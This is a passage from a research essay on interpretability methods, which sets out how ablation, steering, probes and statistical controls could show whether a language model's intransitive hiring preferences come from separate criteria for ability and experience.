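Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, intervened during a choice. They used a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but the prompt attaches pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. Keeling and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure became intense enough.

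Bianco and Shiller built probes for a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, from the difference between its average activations on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts. The probes separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the first layers onward, but they were tested on the same prompts used to fit them, which makes the result weaker evidence. A method that only counted words also did reasonably well, scoring 0.74 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

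The direction had little effect on the choice. Before any intervention, the log-odds of 2 over 3 were 1.25, so 2 had 78 per cent of the probability on those two answers. Ablating the direction at layer 15 lowered the log-odds to 1.125, or 75 per cent. Replacing the whole activation there with the average for pain or for pleasure changed nothing.

Steering had a larger effect, but only at extreme strengths. With α = 200, the log-odds rose by 0.94, and with α = −200 they fell by 1.56, enough to make 3 the preferred choice. Values of α between −2 and 2 had almost no effect, and steering at layer 13 shifted the choice in the opposite direction. To check that their steering setup worked, Bianco and Shiller also steered along the direction that separates the output tokens "2" and "3", which changed the log-odds by 50 or more.

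Pain and pleasure may still matter to the model's choice. The ablation covered only one layer at the last token, so later layers could still get information about pain from earlier tokens. The contrast set may also have been wrong. Pain attached to 3 favors choosing 2, and so does pleasure attached to 2. A direction that separates pain prompts from pleasure prompts therefore may not track what makes 2 attractive. Comparing prompts that mention pain with otherwise identical prompts that don't would be a better way to find a direction that does.

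### Knowing about an attribute and acting on it

In 2023, an early edit to a maze-solving network succeeded, but the result is hard to interpret. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network learned to head for both the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese.

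In 100 mazes, researchers looked at the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. Experimenters should therefore try both weakening and strengthening each criterion, since someone who had only added the cheese vector would have wrongly concluded that it was irrelevant.

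Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 cheese-tracking channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 per cent. A network that can't locate the cheese won't head for it, even if the goal of reaching it is intact, so these edits don't separate the goal from information about where the cheese is.

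The same problem arises with the hiring machines because both need the experience scores. To show that an edit removed a criterion, the experimenter should leave the edit in place and ask the model which candidate has more experience.

| Reports experience correctly? | Choice depends on experience? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The edit removed the use of experience in the choice |
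| No | No | The edit removed the information |
| Yes | Yes | The edit missed the relevant computation |
| No | Yes | The edit damaged the model's ability to report |

The factual question should be about as hard as the choice. A model can answer "How many years of experience does B have?" by copying a number from the prompt, even if it can no longer compare the two candidates' experience. Asking "Which candidate has more experience?" about the same close pairs is a fairer test.

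In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to the first row of the table. They used abstract descriptions to train probes for ten values, including curiosity, courage and equality, then steered six language models along the resulting directions. Steering shifted the models' decisions between concrete actions, and their judgments of whether an event involved a value. It did not change their judgments of whether an abstract description was about that value.

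This looks like a change in how values influence decisions, not in how the model understands them. However, in the concrete-event tests, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases where the model's answer was not already extreme. They don't describe the same filter for the abstract descriptions, which GPT-4o had written to be clearly relevant or irrelevant. The abstract answers may have stayed the same because they were already too extreme to shift.

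Even a clear result in the first row wouldn't prove that experience had its own evaluator. A single evaluator might use one copy of the experience scores while the model uses another to answer factual questions. Removing the evaluator's copy would then stop experience from affecting the choice but leave the factual answers correct.

Reversing what counts as good can provide further evidence. If an employer wants a trainee with little experience, a direction that tracks the amount of experience should still score the veteran above the novice, while a direction that tracks how well the candidate's experience suits the job should score the novice higher. Gilg and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their preference vector, which scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones under Gemma's default persona but 1.15 points below them under the evil persona. A probe trained on a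 separate text encoder still scored the harmless responses higher. An experimenter would want the scoring of experience to reverse while the scoring of ability stayed the same.

### Cycles that disappear for the wrong reason

If an ablation lowers all three of the cycle's choice probabilities from 0.8 to 0.5, it has only made the choices random. Damage to almost any part of the choice process could do this.

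To detect flattening, the experimenter should record probabilities and include control pairs. If the edit removes only the experience criterion, the model should still strongly prefer the more able of two candidates who have equal experience but differ widely in ability. If it doesn't, the edit has damaged the model's choices more generally.

A preference can also move towards 50:50 without damage to the model. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studied models that associate an item with one identity more than another. Blocking the attention link between the item and the related identity moved the preference for that identity towards 50:50 in every model, while blocking the link to the unrelated identity never reduced it, so the effect was specific to the link that had favored the choice. Under the threshold rule, removing the experience criterion should likewise move A–B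 and B–C towards 50:50 but leave C's win over A intact.

Overlap between directions can also make the results misleading. If the directions for experience and ability have a cosine similarity of c, ablating experience multiplies differences along the ability direction by 1 − c². With c = 0.6, ability loses 36 per cent of its effect. With c near 1, removing either direction removes nearly all of the effect of both, and the model chooses close to evenly between the options.

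Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, dealt with overlap when they studied how models assign responsibility and blame. They trained probes for five considerations, including intention and obligation, and subtracted from each direction the part that the other four could account for. For two directions of length 1, the correction is

v′ = v_exp − (v_exp·v_abil)v_abil,

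after which the experimenter rescales v′ to length 1. This protects ability, but it could also discard activity that the experience criterion really uses. Running the experiment with both the original and the corrected direction would show whether the conclusion depends on the correction.

A direction may also overlap with the answer label. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about whether behavior was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. When they reassigned the letters but kept the directions fixed, steering mainly promoted the original letter. With A meaning "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", it shifted the scores by 3.00 towards the original target letter and by −0.33 towards the intended meaning.

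The result varied with the task. On one set of everyday moral judgments, the steering followed the answers' meaning more than their letters. A control is to find the direction with one assignment of labels, then test it with the labels swapped. If removing "experience" actually makes the model avoid answer 1, the change in the cycle will follow the label.

### Cycles that survive for the wrong reason

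An ablation that misses part of a criterion's influence can leave the cycle intact. The additive employer's cycle persists when experience has between 75 and 150 per cent of its original strength. If the ablated direction carries only a fifth of experience's influence, ablation leaves 80 per cent and the cycle survives. Double ablation leaves 60 per cent, and the ranking C, B, A replaces the cycle.

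Redundancy of this kind is common. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Changing the names disrupted the model's preference for the right name, and patching a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, restored it. Munigety also found features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the preference for its name, but with 15 removed together the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts. The more sharply a feature distinguished names, the less it tended to affect the answer (a correlation of −0.56), so the direction that best tracks experience may not be the best one to ablate.

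Mini and colleagues found a similar pattern in the maze network. Editing all 11 cheese channels redirected the network somewhat better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better than either. This suggests that other parts of the network also tracked the cheese.

To deal with redundancy, the experimenter can remove several directions at once. After removing the first, they train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat. If the columns of U are these directions, at right angles and each of length 1, the combined ablation is

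h ← h − UUᵀh.

Removing more directions increases the risk of flattening, so the results should be compared with those from removing the same number of random directions. The later directions should also be tested on new topics. When Gilg and colleagues removed their preference vector and trained new probes, the probes still worked on familiar topics but generalized poorly to unfamiliar ones, probably because they had learned facts about particular topics.

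An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied choices between earlier and later rewards in Qwen3-4B. The model's preference was easiest to read at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

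The patching experiments in Gemma suggest why a layer where a probe can read a preference can still be a poor place to intervene. Patching a single layer from 28 to 34 flipped more than half the choices, but patching layer 35 flipped almost none, even though a probe could still read the preference there. The rest of the network had evidently finished using the preference by that layer, so editing it there would come too late to change most choices.

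The experimenter can check the layer before testing any triple. When two candidates have the same ability, the model should clearly prefer the one with more experience. Ablating experience should bring that choice close to 50:50 without changing the choice between candidates who differ only in ability. If the ablation doesn't shift the first choice, a cycle that survives it in the main experiment is very weak evidence that the cycle doesn't depend on experience. The test should not reuse the pairs used to select the layer and the strength.

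### Random and shuffled-label controls

Any edit to the activations may change some choices, so the experimenter needs to know how much change to expect from an edit unrelated to the criterion. Yu and colleagues compared the real edit with two others that matched it in layer, position and size. One used a random direction. The other used a direction from a probe trained on the same texts with shuffled labels, which shows what the training procedure picks up when the labels are unrelated to the texts.

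An effect counted only if the real direction moved judgments the predicted way more reliably than either control or no edit at all. Across five models, two kinds of judgment and five considerations, 33 of the 50 combinations passed at 60 per cent of the network's depth. Only six passed at 20 per cent depth and nine at the final layer, although the considerations were readable in most middle and later layers.

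An ablation experiment should compare the criterion's direction with many random directions, because the effect of removing a random direction varies widely. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, it changed between 4 and 25 per cent of choices, depending on the direction and layer. If removing the direction for experience ended a fifth of a model's cycles, removing a random direction might have done as much. The experimenter should therefore measure how often a random direction ends at least as many cycles as the criterion's direction. They should also match the amount of activity removed, since a direction along which the activations barely vary is a weak control.

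Requiring several predictions to hold at once makes a lucky result less likely. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applied this approach to features that seemed to detect grammatical errors. Removing the features had to affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones alone, and have a larger effect than removing the same number of random features. For the hiring cycle, each removal should change only the pairs predicted for it, and neither a random direction nor one fitted to shuffled labels should reproduce both patterns.

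## Which combination of results would favour each explanation

A planned triple, a salience sweep and an ablation each leave more than one explanation possible, but the remaining explanations differ between tests. Running all three on one model with the same candidates would rule out more explanations than any one test alone.

### One experiment on five imaginary models

The experiment has four stages.

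1. Measure how the model trades ability against experience. Use the result to write 20 triples that should produce cycles and 20 controls that should not, and record the predictions.
2. Ask about every pair in both orders and in ten wordings.
3. Ask again with prompts that make experience count about twice as much, then with prompts that do the same for ability.
4. Find a direction for each criterion using other texts. Remove each direction in turn while the model answers the prompts from stage 2, and remove control directions for comparison. With each edit in place, also ask which candidate has more ability and which has more experience.

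Now imagine five models that compare the candidates A (ability 2, experience 6), B (3 and 4) and C (4 and 2).

- The noise model adds twice a candidate's ability to their experience, so all three candidates tie at 10. It chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a small first sample happened to show a cycle.
- The format model ignores the candidates and picks the first one 80 per cent of the time.
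- The mixture model follows the experience ranking without error in 40 per cent of answers and a noisy ability ranking in the other 60 per cent. Doubling a criterion's importance doubles its odds of deciding an answer, and removing a criterion gives every answer to the other.
- The attribute-wise model counts an experience gap at face value and an ability gap as 1.2 times its square. The winner's margin is then 0.8 in every pair, and the scale is set so that this margin wins 80 per cent of the time.
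- The single-evaluator model makes the same choices as the attribute-wise model but judges each pair as a whole, with no separate part for ability or experience.

The table gives invented percentages for A over B, B over C, and C over A. "Original order" means the questions "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?". From the third row down, the figures are averages over both orders.

| | Noise | Format effect | Mixture of rankings | Attribute-wise comparison | One context-sensitive evaluator |
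|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 80, 80 | 56, 56, 53 | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Reversed order | 50, 50, 50 | 20, 20, 20 | 56, 56, 53 | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Experience counts double | 88, 88, 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 69, 69, 38 | 99, 99, <1 | 99, 99, <1 |
| Ability counts double | 12, 12, 98 | 50, 50, 50 | 45, 45, 66 | 33, 33, >99 | 33, 33, >99 |
| Experience criterion removed | 12, 12, 98 | 50, 50, 50 | 27, 27, 88 | 11, 11, >99 | 80, 80, 80 |
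| Ability criterion removed | 88, 88, 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 100, 100, 0 | 97, 97, <1 | 80, 80, 80 |

The noise model and the attribute-wise model predict the same rankings in the last four rows. Both rank the candidates C, B, A when experience is left out and A, B, C when ability is left out, because the noise model's weighted sum also has a term for each attribute. Only the first two rows distinguish the models. An experimenter who skipped those rows, or collected too few answers to be sure of their results, could mistake a weighted sum for two conflicting criteria.

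The last two columns differ only under ablation, and only if the edit leaves the model's knowledge of the scores intact. The factual questions in stage 4 check whether it does.

### How many answers the experiment needs

Three true probabilities of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which is above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings. If the experimenter collects n independent answers per pair, and each choice has probability p, the standard error of the sum is

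√( 3p(1 − p) / n ).

With 50 answers per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.10, so the sum exceeds the limit by about four standard errors. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error is about 0.15, and the sum exceeds the limit by less than three standard errors.

Weaker cycles require far more data. Exceeding the limit by four standard errors takes 48 answers per pair at p = 0.8, 144 at 0.75 and 1,008 at 0.7. The mixture model's cycle never exceeds the limit, so the experimenter can only try to show that all three majorities are real. Showing that a 53 per cent preference is above one half by two standard errors takes more than 1,000 answers.

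These figures assume that the 50 answers are a fair sample of the ways to ask the question. Suppose the experimenter uses ten wordings, and each choice probability varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1. That variation alone gives the sum a standard error of about 0.055, and neither collecting more answers to the same ten prompts nor reading the token probabilities directly would reduce it.

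A sum above 2 is not enough without a majority cycle. Birnbaum shows that a person with a single ranking can reach a sum of 2.1 just by making errors more often on one pair than on the other two.

Requiring both results deals with this case. In Birnbaum's model, errors pull each choice probability towards one half. If all three observed probabilities are above one half and their sum is above 2, the error-free probabilities must be at least as high, so their sum must also be above 2. No mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2, so a mixture with such errors added cannot produce both observed results.

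### Testing many triples

Testing 20 unrelated triples at the 5 per cent level could give a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by 20, so that each triple must clear the limit by about 2.8 standard errors. A true 0.8 cycle would typically pass this test with 50 answers per pair and fail it with 20.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Such corrections can change whether a result counts as significant. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering an OLMo language model in two opposite directions. At one steering strength, both 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, but after Holm's correction both p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect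 was significant.

Choosing the triples in advance lets the experimenter make one prediction about the whole set. A coin-flipping model would show eight or more of the 20 predicted cycles only about once in 500 experiments. If the experimenter instead searched all 20.7 million triples in Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes, a single triple would need to exceed the limit by nearly six standard errors.

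### Calibration on models with planted weights

The experimenter should try the method on models whose workings are known before applying it to others. Researchers have already built some that could serve as a starting point.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

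The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices per agent and estimated the weights behind their answers. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning can therefore plant a trade-off accurately enough for an experimenter to design triples around it.

The models' reports of their weights were less accurate, correlating with the estimates at 0.54 and 0.50. Training the models to report the weights of some agents raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for other agents.

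Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the exercise on open Qwen3 models, whose internals they could edit. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that an experimenter can train and switch off without changing the original network. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, eventually reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the planted weights.

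Their results also show that an ablation calibrated on one version of a model could easily edit the wrong layer in another version. They trained 32 pairs of adapters on two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one of which had more earlier training. Both adapters in a pair learned the same character's choices from the same data. All 64 resulting models chose accurately, but the layer that mattered most for the choice was, on average, layer 38 for one version and layer 49 for the other.

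If one of these models has learned its task perfectly, it cannot have a true preference cycle, because the agents all use weighted sums. Such models are therefore suitable for the control with a single criterion plus noise. The experimenter could train one on choices drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, with twice the ability plus the experience as the score. The full method should then detect no stable cycle.

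### Planting a cycle

To plant a cycle, the experimenter has to change the rule that generates the training choices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, did this for reward models, networks trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. They took replies already rated separately for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following, and looked for sets of three where, for example, A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They then labelled each pair by the rating that completed the cycle.

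They built four datasets of 216 to 363 examples and trained two kinds of reward model on each. A standard model, which gives each reply one score, correctly predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent of the labels, while a model that gives each reply a vector predicted 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare the standard model's accuracy with random guessing, but it can reach at most 67 per cent on complete triples, because any ranking of three options gets at least one pair in a cycle wrong.

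The vector model shows how one evaluator can represent a cycle. In its simplest form, each reply is a point on a circle, and the log-odds of preferring A to B are proportional to

sin(θ_B − θ_A),

where θ is the reply's angle. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same margin. The labels came from several criteria, but a model of this kind can fit them without a separate part for honesty or helpfulness. Training on choices plants a pattern of behaviour, not the mechanism that produced it.

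To plant the mechanism too, an experimenter could train one adapter on choices where only ability differs and another on choices where only experience differs. A fixed formula would combine their outputs, giving disproportionate weight to large ability gaps. Switching off one adapter would show how removing that criterion affects the cycle, and ablating the corresponding direction should have the same effect. A third adapter, trained on the combined system's choices, would make the same choices but might not have separate parts.

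For that third adapter, Plunkett and colleagues' 50 random choices per agent would probably be too few. Most random pairs have an obvious winner under both a weighted sum and a curved rule, so the training set should concentrate on close trade-offs. The experimenter should keep whole triples out of training, so that a cycle on new candidates can't come from memorised choices.

Training also has to continue long enough for the model to learn the cycle. When Huang and colleagues planted a cycle of three replies alongside a fourth that beat them all, their models first learned to recognise the best reply, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent. They then learned the cycle, and accuracy approached 100 per cent. A model stopped at 75 per cent would therefore look well trained but contain no cycle.

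The experimenter needs several models of each kind to estimate how often the method is wrong. Even if the method does not find two criteria in any of 20 single-criterion models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### When the results disagree

Suppose the cycle ends when a prompt tells the model to give experience more weight, but continues when the experimenter ablates the model's representation of experience. The prompt result shows that the choices respond to experience, or at least to an instruction about it. The ablation result is weak evidence until the experimenter has checked whether the edit was strong enough.

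In the invented attribute-wise model, an edit that removed a third of experience's influence would leave the cycle in place. Between two equally able candidates 2 points apart in experience, the model would still choose the more experienced one 91 per cent of the time, down from 97. If choices between that control pair instead fall to 50:50 and the cycle continues, the edit removed experience's influence on simple choices. The model may then use another copy of the information about experience when the attributes conflict, or the cycle may depend on something the experimenter hasn't considered.

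If removing ability leaves the ranking A, B, C, while removing experience leaves the cycle unchanged, that is good evidence that the cycle depends on ability. It does not rule out a role for experience, because A, B, C is the experience ranking and something must be producing it. The direction used to remove experience may be a poor one. The experimenter could remove both directions together. If the ranking A, B, C remains, the model either has another route to experience or is using a third attribute that ranks the candidates the same way. New triples in which experience and the third attribute give different rankings would distinguish these explanations. Even then, the successful ablation of ability would not favour two criteria over a single evaluator, since a single evaluator that lost its information about ability would also rank by experience.

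If every ablation ends the cycle, even ablation of random directions, the result is not evidence about either criterion. The edits may be damaging the choice process, or one preference in the cycle may be weak. In the mixture model, C beats A only 53 per cent of the time, so almost any disturbance could reverse that preference.

The usual control for damage is a random direction, but this may be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports adding vectors that represent a task to two models. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but three other structured vectors of that length had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. A random control alone would have made the right vector's effect look specific. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the comparison vectors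 exceeded 0.085. The hiring experiment's controls should therefore include directions for real but irrelevant properties, such as the candidates' home towns.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a stricter control that uses random directions chosen to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The real directions still had an average effect of 0.124, while the controls stayed near zero. If ablating the real direction ended a cycle but ablating controls matched in this way did not, the result would be hard to attribute to general damage.

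A cycle may also appear only when the model adopts a particular persona. That shows that the persona prompt changes how the model weighs its criteria, but not that the persona has criteria of its own. If a persona lowered the attribute-wise model's multiplier for ability from 1.2 to 0.9, the cycle would become the ranking A, B, C, even though the model would still be using the same two criteria in the same way. The experimenter should measure the trade-off again under each persona and design new triples to match. If cycles then appear where predicted under both, the original difference was only in weighting.

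Applying the same ablation under both personas is a useful further test, but the ablated direction may represent something different in each. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's answers to open-ended questions along the assistant's preference vector, the "evil" persona became more evil, while the ordinary assistant showed no measurable change of that kind. Such a difference could explain why an ablation ends the cycle in only one persona, so the experimenter should check the direction on simple control pairs under each persona before comparing the cycles.

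### The explanations that stay hardest to separate

A mixture of rankings and a single noisy evaluator can be very hard to tell apart. In the table, both lead to the same two rankings after ablation, and the mixture's cycle is so weak that detecting it takes more than 1,000 answers per pair. Even a clear cycle might not distinguish them if its sum is below 2, since Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several rankings.

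The hardest problem is distinguishing several criteria that feed one final evaluator from one evaluator that uses several attributes. In the first design, the network computes separate verdicts on ability and experience before it chooses. In the second, it computes the choice directly from the candidates' scores. Like the two hiring machines, the two designs can make identical choices.

Measuring the weights more precisely doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because the weights describe only the model's behaviour. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted attribute weights to language models' judgments and found them reproducible within each model, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. The paper notes the same limitation.

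The experimenter has to look for the separate verdicts inside the network. One way is to use two prompts with the same gap in ability, one where experience favours A and another where it favours B, and copy the activations that seem to carry the experience verdict from the second prompt into the first. If the network has a separate verdict on experience, the choice should shift towards B, but the model should still name A as the more experienced candidate, and a change in ability should affect the choice as much as before. The same activations should also carry the experience verdict in a different decision, such as whom to promote.

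Atkinson and colleagues scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to two tasks, making choices and reporting the weights, and measured the overlap. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported their weights accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. An experimenter could also make this comparison between choices that depend only on ability and choices that depend only on experience. If the criteria are separate, the two kinds of choice should use different parts of the network before converging on a shared final stage.

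Low overlap would not be conclusive, because even a single evaluator has to read the two attributes from different places in the prompt. The measure is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate models, so it could distinguish groups of models but not reliably classify an individual one.

If the experimenter could remove, reverse and transplant each verdict without affecting the other, the results would strongly favour distinct criteria. Someone could still describe the whole network as one evaluator with two intermediate steps, but they would no longer be disagreeing about how the network produces the cycle.
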